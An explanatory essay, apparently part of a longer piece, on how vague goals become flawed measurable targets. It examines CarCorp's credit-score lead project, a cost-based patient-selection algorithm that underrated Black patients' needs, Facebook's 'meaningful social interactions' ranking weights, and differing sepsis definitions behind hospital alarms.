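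Like any collection of failures, these percentages don't show how often the same problems occur in runs that succeed. Cemri and colleagues compare successful and failed runs, but the numbers are small. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* makes the same comparison for its own agents and finds that not checking an answer, or checking it badly, strongly predicts that the task will fail. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

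### What is a good lead?

Samir Passi was able to watch a project's goal change while people worked on it, which survey answers and labels do not show. From June to November 2017, Passi worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which knew that the purpose was research. Passi wrote more than 400 pages of field notes and conducted over 50 interviews. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows one of the company's projects, which Passi did not lead. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes what is evidently the same project under other pseudonyms and adds some details about how it went.

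The project was for a subsidiary that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp. CarCorp collected details from people who wanted a car loan but had bad credit or little credit history, and sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

That is a vague goal by any standard, and the business team had been discussing it for a long time. Some thought quality depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car that the person wanted. The meaning then narrowed in five steps:

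| A good lead is one that... | Who chose this | Why |
|---|---|---|
| brings the dealer business | Business team | Everyone could agree on it |
| can get financing | Business team | A dealer cannot sell to someone who cannot get a loan |
| this particular dealer would finance | Business and data science teams | Dealers approve loans by different rules |
| has a high credit score | Business team, after the data scientists ruled out the previous version | CarCorp had some credit data, but few records of dealers' decisions |
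| has a credit score above 500 | Business analysts | The credit data came in overlapping ranges |

Textbooks on requirements recommend the first three steps. People with different ideas of quality talked and settled on a definition close to what the dealers were paying for. That definition gave the data scientists a matching problem, in which they had to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead.

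A model can learn this only from dealers' past decisions. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little incentive to report which ones they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information and told the business team to invest in collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

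They turned to credit scores. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, but some of its partners supplied approximate ranges for about 100,000 leads, or 10% of the total. The business analysts had found that these ranges helped predict who would get financing. They wondered whether machine learning could estimate the ranges for the other 90%.

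The partners divided the scale differently, so a score of 490 could fall in the 476–525 range at one and the 451–500 range at another. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the analysts suggested a shortcut. The model would only need to predict whether a lead's score was above or below 500, because market research, and to some extent word of mouth, indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely.

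But 500 is in the middle of the 476–525 range, where many of the leads fell. With those leads included, the models did little better than chance. Adding free tax and housing data for each zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist said they could find out whether it was useful only by buying it, and they decided against it.

Passi and Jackson report that the data scientist later reached 76% accuracy by deleting every lead in the 476–525 range. By their definition, this means that 76% of the leads the model placed above 500 belonged there. How good that is depends on the mix of remaining leads. If three quarters of them had scores above 500, a model that placed every lead above 500 would do about as well. Deleting the borderline leads also removed the cases where CarCorp most needed a prediction, and the company would still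 have received such leads every day.

The business team did not like the numbers and could not tell how the model reached its answers. The director of data science wanted a pilot to see whether lenders found the leads better, and was willing to call the project a failure if they did not, but the business team did not trust the model enough to try one. The company halted the project about two months after the discussion of Experian's data.

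### Was the vague goal to blame?

The project began with a vague goal, but the teams cleared up most of the vagueness early on. The trouble was that they could not measure what they had agreed on. In a collection of failed projects, this one would still count as evidence against vagueness, because it started with a vague goal and failed. Everyone at CarCorp could see that a credit score was standing in for a dealer's decision, so the later steps were not unnoticed misreadings like the one in the water-tank example.

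Over time, the teams seem to have lost sight of how much the substitution changed. In November, after the project had ended, a business analyst told Passi that it had been so hard because people have thousands of different reasons for bad credit, and the data could not capture them. Passi and Barocas point out that this explains why it is hard to tell which side of 500 a person is on, but not why it is hard to find good leads, which was the original goal.

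The two targets would also have led to different systems. Suppose a dealer has often financed people with scores around 480. A matching model would send that dealer more of them, but the threshold model would treat them all as bad leads, and some might never reach any dealer. Passi and Barocas do not think matching is clearly fairer. It gives borrowers more chances, but it also repeats any biases in dealers' past decisions, which a threshold might counteract. They did not see anyone on the project debate this. Business needs, the cost of data and what the data could support influenced the choice far more.

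An earlier question could still have helped, but only if it was about data. If someone had asked at the outset whether CarCorp knew which leads its dealers had financed, the company might have started collecting those records or dropped the project sooner. But the teams could not have known in advance that the free data would be useless, and they never found out whether Experian's would have been useful. Passi and Barocas argue that this is why working out the problem takes trial and revision, although guides for practitioners tend to treat it as mainly the first phase of a project.

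The model never went into use, so CarCorp did not have a specification failure. It might have had one if the model had worked, because accurate predictions of credit scores would have looked like success even if the leads were no better. Only a test with lenders, like the pilot the director proposed, could have shown whether the leads had improved.

### Notes from before the outcome

Passi's field notes are unusual because some were written before anyone knew the company would halt the project, so hindsight could not affect them. In these notes, the data scientist complained on 13 June 2017 that too many leads were in the 476–525 range, and the team discussed Experian on 16 June.

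The protection is only partial. On 1 November the project manager described the original goal in an interview, and on 8 November the business analyst described how the team had narrowed it. Both were speaking after the halt, so the account of the earliest steps, which matter most for judging how vague the goal was, relies partly on memory. Passi and Barocas chose this project for their paper because the work of defining the problem stood out in it, although they say they saw similar dynamics in several others. Business staff were also reluctant to criticise the data science team to Passi, who worked on it, and offered remarks such as "your team did its best".

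Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes a longer study by researchers embedded with AI developers at a fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. Arvind Karunakaran, an assistant professor of engineering at Stanford, suspects that something goes wrong in the "very early stages of interaction" between developers and other employees. The problem could be a vague goal, but it could also be mistrust or missing data, and CarCorp had all three.

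A single project cannot show how often vague goals lead to failure, or what would have happened to the same project with a clearer one. Passi and Jackson describe another project at the same company that illustrates this. It was meant to predict which customers of a different subsidiary were about to cancel. That subsidiary's chief technology officer told Passi that the model's first priority should be to catch everyone likely to leave, even if staff also contacted many customers who were not. The data scientists had done nearly the opposite, tuning it to avoid false alarms about customers who were going to stay. The better of their two models had an accuracy of only about 30%. The business analysts still found the results useful within minutes, because the factors the models relied on matched their own intuition, and they agreed to a pilot. The CarCorp project never reached a pilot, even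 though its two teams had agreed on what they wanted.

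## A health-care programme that ranked patients by cost instead of need

CarCorp halted its project before the substitute target could affect anyone, but a similar substitution went into use in American health care. Many hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Because this help is expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

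*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. The tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the insurance claims behind the scores and the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, outputs and target together. The hospital automatically marked patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctor, who decided whether the programme would help them.

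### How accurate cost predictions understated need

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had $5,147 in medical costs the next year and white patients had $4,995.

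But spending depends on how much care people get as well as how ill they are. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that some doctors perceive them differently. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

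Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same four conditions, but next year the white patient's care will cost $10,000 and the Black patient's $8,200. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the Black patient lower, and the Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score.

In the hospital's records, Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier medical studies that the difference in blood pressure implies 7.6% higher mortality and the difference in diabetes implies 30% higher mortality. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the costs themselves understated illness.

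On average, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Someone who looked only at average spending would have missed the problem, because more was spent on Black patients.

### Changing only the target

To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same data and in the same way. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each algorithm on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients that each one ranked highest.

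| What the algorithm learned to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Black patients' share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Only the target changed, so it must account for the difference. This is much firmer evidence than a comparison of separate projects could give.

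Each algorithm does best on the outcome it learned to predict, so the table can't show which target is right. That depends on what the programme is for, which somebody has to decide. The table does weaken the usual defence of the cost target, which is that these programmes are partly meant to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes don't reduce every kind of cost. They increase spending on primary care and help at home, and work mainly by preventing medical crises that lead to very expensive treatment.

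A payer who wants savings should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs. The total-cost algorithm was worse at finding them than the avoidable-cost algorithm, and barely better than the one that predicted chronic conditions. Total cost was a poor target both for helping the sickest patients and for preventing expensive emergencies. The total-cost algorithm was best only at finding people who would be expensive, whether or not the programme could reduce their costs.

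The paper's best-known figure, given in its abstract, is that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That final share is larger than any in the table and comes from a simulation. The researchers started with the commercial algorithm's top 3% and replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm can know in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black patients, so it never brought in a sick white patient with a low score. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

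A count of chronic conditions is probably closer to need than cost is, but it too can make people with poor access to doctors look healthier than they are, because a condition usually enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates this with a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. The model's scores underestimated the risk for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

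After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the sample, the predictors or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, since the new target included health and the test measured health. But the size of the drop suggests that the manufacturer could remove most of the bias while keeping cost as part of the target.

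All of these tests used past records. Nobody enrolled patients under the new targets, so the results do not show whether anyone's health would have improved. They also do not show whether the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, as health systems assume.

### Could the doctors make up for it?

In the cancelled Dutch project, people seem to have caught most misreadings of the requirements before they did damage. The hospital's doctors had a similar chance to catch errors, because they saw information from the records of every patient above the 55th percentile and could recommend people whom the score had ranked too low.

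The doctors' decisions made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had filled the same places at random from patients with similar scores, a gap that their own test could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative matters also affected enrolment, not just the doctors' choices. Still, the doctors' review did not correct the initial mistake of ranking patients by cost instead of need.

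### A vague need and an explicit cost

*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) traces how developers changed the programmes' goal as they turned it into a target. The programmes are for the patients who will benefit most. Developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and many then used cost to measure need. Each substitution made the task easier, since nobody can observe a future benefit, while insurers record every cost. But measuring need by cost hides differences in access to care between people with the same needs.

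"Need" was open to interpretation. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers use cost as a stand-in for future health needs, while others want to predict cost itself to reduce total spending, which makes the goal ambiguous.

The cost target was precise and easy to check, and the algorithm met it. The explanation that fits best is therefore that the requirement was clear but wrong, and that the vagueness of "need" made the error easier to miss. Somebody had to compare the target with the programme's purpose to catch it.

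It is less certain that nobody questioned the choice of cost. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until their analysis was complete, and they do not describe how it chose cost. Perhaps its developers considered other targets and rejected them. Cost was also a normal choice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, the abstract of a talk by Obermeyer, calls the evidence for a "problem formulation error" only "suggestive". The manufacturer's willingness to repeat the analysis and try a new target fits an oversight better than a deliberate choice, but only notes like the ones Passi took at CarCorp could show which it was.

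### Would an early question have been enough?

If someone had asked at the start what "need" meant, everyone might have agreed that the patients with the greatest need were those who would cost the most. It would have been better to ask whether two equally sick patients could have different costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone on the team who knew this, and knew that the target was cost, could have predicted the direction of the error before training began, without collecting any data.

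They could not have predicted its size, or known how little avoidable cost they would miss by switching to a health target. Routine checks would have missed the problem, because only comparing scores with actual illness could reveal it. The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were accurate for both groups. A check of who was selected would also have looked reassuring, since Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the commercial algorithm's top group.

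The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own records, so it had the data for that comparison. Unlike at CarCorp, an early question here could have led to a test the team was able to run.

The test doesn't need a large sample. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the same three targets and identified the least biased one using 1,024 patients, balanced by race. Someone still has to supply health data for those patients.

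Developers who have only cost data can also sometimes improve their models by leaving out some predictors. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which are synthetic to protect patients' privacy. It compared simple and complex models trained to predict cost, and tested how well each identified people who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Using fewer predictors could make the scores both more accurate and fairer, so when the target is flawed, more information can make a model worse at its intended task.

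### What has changed since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues reported a successful test of the improvements and a plan to include them in a future version of the algorithm, but did not report a release. They also offered other organisations free help removing bias from health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Later guidance for developers, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022), has them ask at the design stage whether the prediction target is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs or outcomes.

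A 2024 US rule on discrimination in health care applies to tools that support decisions about patients. A guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, explains that the rule covers software and even paper flowcharts, including those that assess a patient's health or eligibility for care. This seems to include an algorithm that selects patients for extra help.

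Health-care organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, but it is unclear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* attributes the uncertainty to changing priorities, a reorganisation at the health department (HHS) and the removal of online guidance. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and these include the section on decision tools.

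The other approach was to make vendors disclose more, and the government is now abandoning it. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. These include the tool's intended use, the data it learned from and its known limits, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that ONC, the federal office for health information technology, issued a final rule on 26 October 2026 that eliminates these "model cards". Most of the rule takes effect in late December.

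ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that removing unnecessary requirements will give developers more time to meet health-care providers' needs. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of health-record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards in its statement.

A model card might have helped a hospital notice that a tool for finding the sickest patients had learned from spending. But the actuaries' evaluation shows that the cost target was never secret, and the industry went on using it. Disclosure helps only if a buyer compares the target with the programme's purpose. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) wants hospital leaders to do more of this work themselves, and provides a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it and sample contract clauses.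 Once the model cards are gone, hospitals may need such clauses to make a vendor tell them what its score predicts.

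## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking

The maker of the health-care algorithm could check its scores against patients' illnesses. Facebook had no such record when it decided in late 2017 that its News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open the site, should favour "meaningful" interactions. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. Mosseri's examples included friends seeking advice or travel recommendations, and a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion". He said that posts that goaded people into commenting would not count, but did not mention posts that start a fight.

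According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement (actions such as commenting and sharing) to fall, but he expected the time people did spend to be more valuable. The stated reason for the change was research suggesting that interacting with other people is better for well-being than passively watching videos.

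### From a phrase to a score

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal documents that show how the company turned "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) into a number. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff built the first version of the MSI score in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response.

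In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry" 5 points, and a "significant" comment 30 points. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose someone posts that their father is home from hospital, and friends send good wishes. A news page posts a provocative article about race, and strangers argue underneath it. With invented counts, and assuming that interactions between friends count in full, the scores are:

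| Interaction | Points each | Family news | Provocative article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 80 likes: 80 | 10 likes: 10 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 20 "love": 100 | 30 "angry": 150 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | none: 0 | 10 reshares: 50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 4 comments: 120 | 40 comments: 1,200 |
| Total | | 300 | 1,410 |
| Multiplier for closeness | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 300 | 423 |

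The argument scores higher even though interactions between strangers count for less. Facebook ranked posts by predicted interactions, along with many other signals, but the calculation shows what the score rewarded. "You are an idiot and a liar" has enough different words to earn 30 points, the same as a kind message of that length.

The weights also fit the survey's findings poorly. People said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. Yet the points for different types vary by a factor of 30, while the multipliers in this example vary by a factor of about three. A long comment from a stranger is worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. A reshare with enough added text earned 30 points, even though many people put a low value on having their posts reshared. They saw this as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

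(Hagey and Horwitz give the same weights for likes, emojis and comments. The two accounts differ on replies to event invitations, for which Metz gives 15 points and Hagey and Horwitz give up to 30.)

### What Facebook's researchers found

The change did some of what Mosseri had promised. According to one internal memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But in the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen.

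That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, which gave it its own reason to complain, but a Facebook researcher looked into it and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. Other popular publishers had the same problem. This is only a correlation, and a provocative story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

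Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to the new ranking. In an internal report from April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. But those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain the rise even if the ranking had no effect.

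The best evidence comes from what happened when Facebook changed the score. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace the main changes to the emoji weights:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Each reaction emoji counts as much as five likes |
| 2018 | All reactions fall to four likes |
| 2020 | All reactions fall to one and a half likes |
| Autumn 2020 | "Angry" falls to zero, while "love" and "sad" rise to two likes |

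Facebook's data scientists found that users got less misinformation and graphic violence after the company cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Users were just as active as before. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

Setting the weight on one emoji to zero was a small change, though. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. In the example above, the provocative article would still score 378 without its angry reactions, because nearly all of its points come from comments. The result is therefore little evidence of what Facebook would have lost by reducing the weight on comments.

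The score also boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

### A vague word or a second goal

Facebook had a reason to prefer a score based on comments and reactions, so the vagueness of "meaningful" may not fully explain its failure. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz report that the change was meant to reverse this decline and to encourage people to write more posts of their own.

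That second goal affected the weights directly. Facebook surveyed people about what they found meaningful, but its experiments with extra likes and comments measured what would make them post more. Staff later judged the score by similar standards. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way of "growing sessions" (visits). Staff also listed MSI among the "core growth metrics" in an undated plan for an experiment in countries at risk of violence.

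By those standards the score did well. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. It was a specification failure only when measured against the company's other goal, the one Zuckerberg and Mosseri had announced.

Facebook's response helps to separate the two explanations. If staff had simply misunderstood what "meaningful" should mean, they could have corrected the score once they knew it rewarded outrage. Researchers warned about the problem in 2018, but "angry" kept a positive weight until autumn 2020. By April 2020, nobody needed a clearer definition to see that fixing such problems could conflict with raising MSI. That month Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to reshare chains beyond political and health posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would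 not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Still, a conflict of goals doesn't explain every delay. Some employees argued that anger is a core human emotion, or that posts that provoke it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A 2019 proposal to weight emotions differently failed partly because the company was wary of distinguishing between emotions. Haugen chose which documents to disclose, so they may overrepresent the disputes that went badly.

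Facebook defended the change in a memo to staff in autumn 2021, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The company wrote that research on well-being had driven the change, and that seeing more from friends and family also meant seeing more from the "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It argued that one platform's ranking cannot explain political polarisation, which began rising in the United States decades before social media. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests of the score before launch, and that MSI was not a "sea change" because the feed already took account of likes, comments and shares. The company may well be right about polarisation, but its own researchers had made the narrower criticism that the score gave publishers and parties a reason to post things that made the feed worse.

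### Do people want what they engage with?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) provides a clean comparison between what people respond to and what they want to see, which the internal documents do not. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

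The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much individual tweets vary.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
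| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The gap between engagement and stated preference was in political tweets, where the algorithm also amplified anger most (+0.75 SD). Facebook's researchers had flagged the same kind of content.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's timeline, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore please its users but do little for the "community" Zuckerberg also promised to help.

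The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Because nobody used the third timeline, the study cannot show whether people would have spent less time on it.

### What it costs to ask

Companies have since tested survey answers in live feeds. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a change to how Facebook ranks short videos. Randomly chosen users rate how well a video matches their interests, and a model trained on their answers predicts everyone else's ratings, which are one input to the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

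The Chinese video company Kuaishou ran a similar trial for a week. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the service and 0.5% in another, while watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. Getting enough answers is difficult. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, so it gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. It also asks only people who have watched for at least seven seconds or half the video, so it learns little about what people skip.

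Both companies got better ratings without lowering engagement. But both added survey answers to a system that still relied heavily on behaviour, and companies have little reason to publish trials that lost them users. The results therefore do not show how ranking a feed mainly by what people say they want would affect engagement.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger departure from engagement ranking without the platforms' help. The study included 9,386 people and used a browser extension to reorder or replace posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Its five rankings favoured content such as constructive posts and reliable news, regardless of what each user had asked for. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These changes were small, at least on desktop computers. Hostility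 between political camps fell slightly, by about 0.03 SD, but users also reported slightly worse experiences (0.038 SD), mostly under the two rankings that added news or posts that challenge political stereotypes.

How people are asked what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When they specified their wishes through a structured manual process instead, the split was nearly even, at 33% to 28%.

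The answers from a single interview may also go out of date. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that people's wishes change as they use a feed, while their clicks keep moving the feed away from what they said they wanted. In their ten-day test with 15 users of YouTube's short videos, wanted content made up 49.3% of the feed for people whom a tool kept asking about their preferences, against 20.3% for people who had to adjust their preferences themselves and hardly ever did. The exact gap is uncertain with so few participants, but a settings page that people rarely revisit is a weak way to clarify what they want.

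### What Facebook could have settled in 2017

Before launch, Facebook surveyed 69,000 people to try to clarify what "meaningful" meant. The survey asked about feedback they gave and received as writers and commenters. But they were also readers, and an argument that means a lot to the two people having it can be miserable for everyone else who reads it. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

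Facebook began asking that kind of question in May 2019, 16 months after announcing the new ranking. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes its surveys on which links were worth people's time. Before the ranking launched, staff could have run a small version by asking people who had seen high-scoring posts whether those posts were worth their time, and separately checking the ones with many hostile comments. That would have given them an acceptance test for "meaningful", which had no agreed measure.

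Early on, when Facebook was giving extra weight to emojis, an employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." A warning like that is useful only if someone has to find out whether it is right.

Some of the damage would have been hard to find before launch, because publishers and political parties do not rewrite their posts to suit a test on a small group of users. One definition of a meaningful interaction also would not have suited every country. Facebook later learned that people in Myanmar saw the "haha" reaction as an insult on posts that were not funny, although the ranking gave it the same points there as elsewhere.

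Because of those problems, Facebook needed to monitor the ranking after launch and decide how much engagement it would give up to fix what it found. Zuckerberg had told the public to expect some loss, but staff had no figure for how much was acceptable. When Stepanov asked for a broader fix in 2020, the company turned out to be willing to give up almost no engagement.

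## Two hospital sepsis alarms built from different definitions

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids sooner are more likely to survive. Many hospitals therefore use software that scans patients' electronic records and alerts staff to those at risk. Unlike Facebook's "meaningful", which had no agreed measure, sepsis has several official definitions, and they pick out different patients.

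Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic health records, sells a sepsis alarm. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built another, called Sepsis Watch. The stated goal of both was early warning of sepsis, but Epic took its definition of sepsis from billing records, while Duke's clinicians agreed on a working definition before anyone built a model.

### When does sepsis begin?

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis. Doctors infer it from signs of infection together with failing organs, and definitions differ on which signs count and when sepsis is considered to have started. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States.

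| Definition | Main use | When sepsis starts | Cases | Median time from arrival to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | First culture or antibiotics, in a patient whose organs are failing | 5,832 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reports on hospital quality | Two or more signs of inflammation, together with organ failure | 2,366 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Counting cases for public health | Earliest of culture, antibiotics and organ failure | 3,881 | 1.7 hours |

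Sepsis-3 identifies almost two and a half times as many patients as SEP-1. The definitions also date the start of sepsis differently, so an alarm three hours after arrival would be too late for a typical Adult Sepsis Event but in good time for a typical case under Sepsis-3 or SEP-1.

Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event also depend on what doctors do, because they count a patient only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. They therefore leave out cases that everyone missed. "Early" is ambiguous too, like "sepsis". It can mean before the patient meets the official criteria or before a doctor suspects sepsis, and a doctor learns something new only from an alarm that is early in the second sense.

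### Sepsis as a billing code

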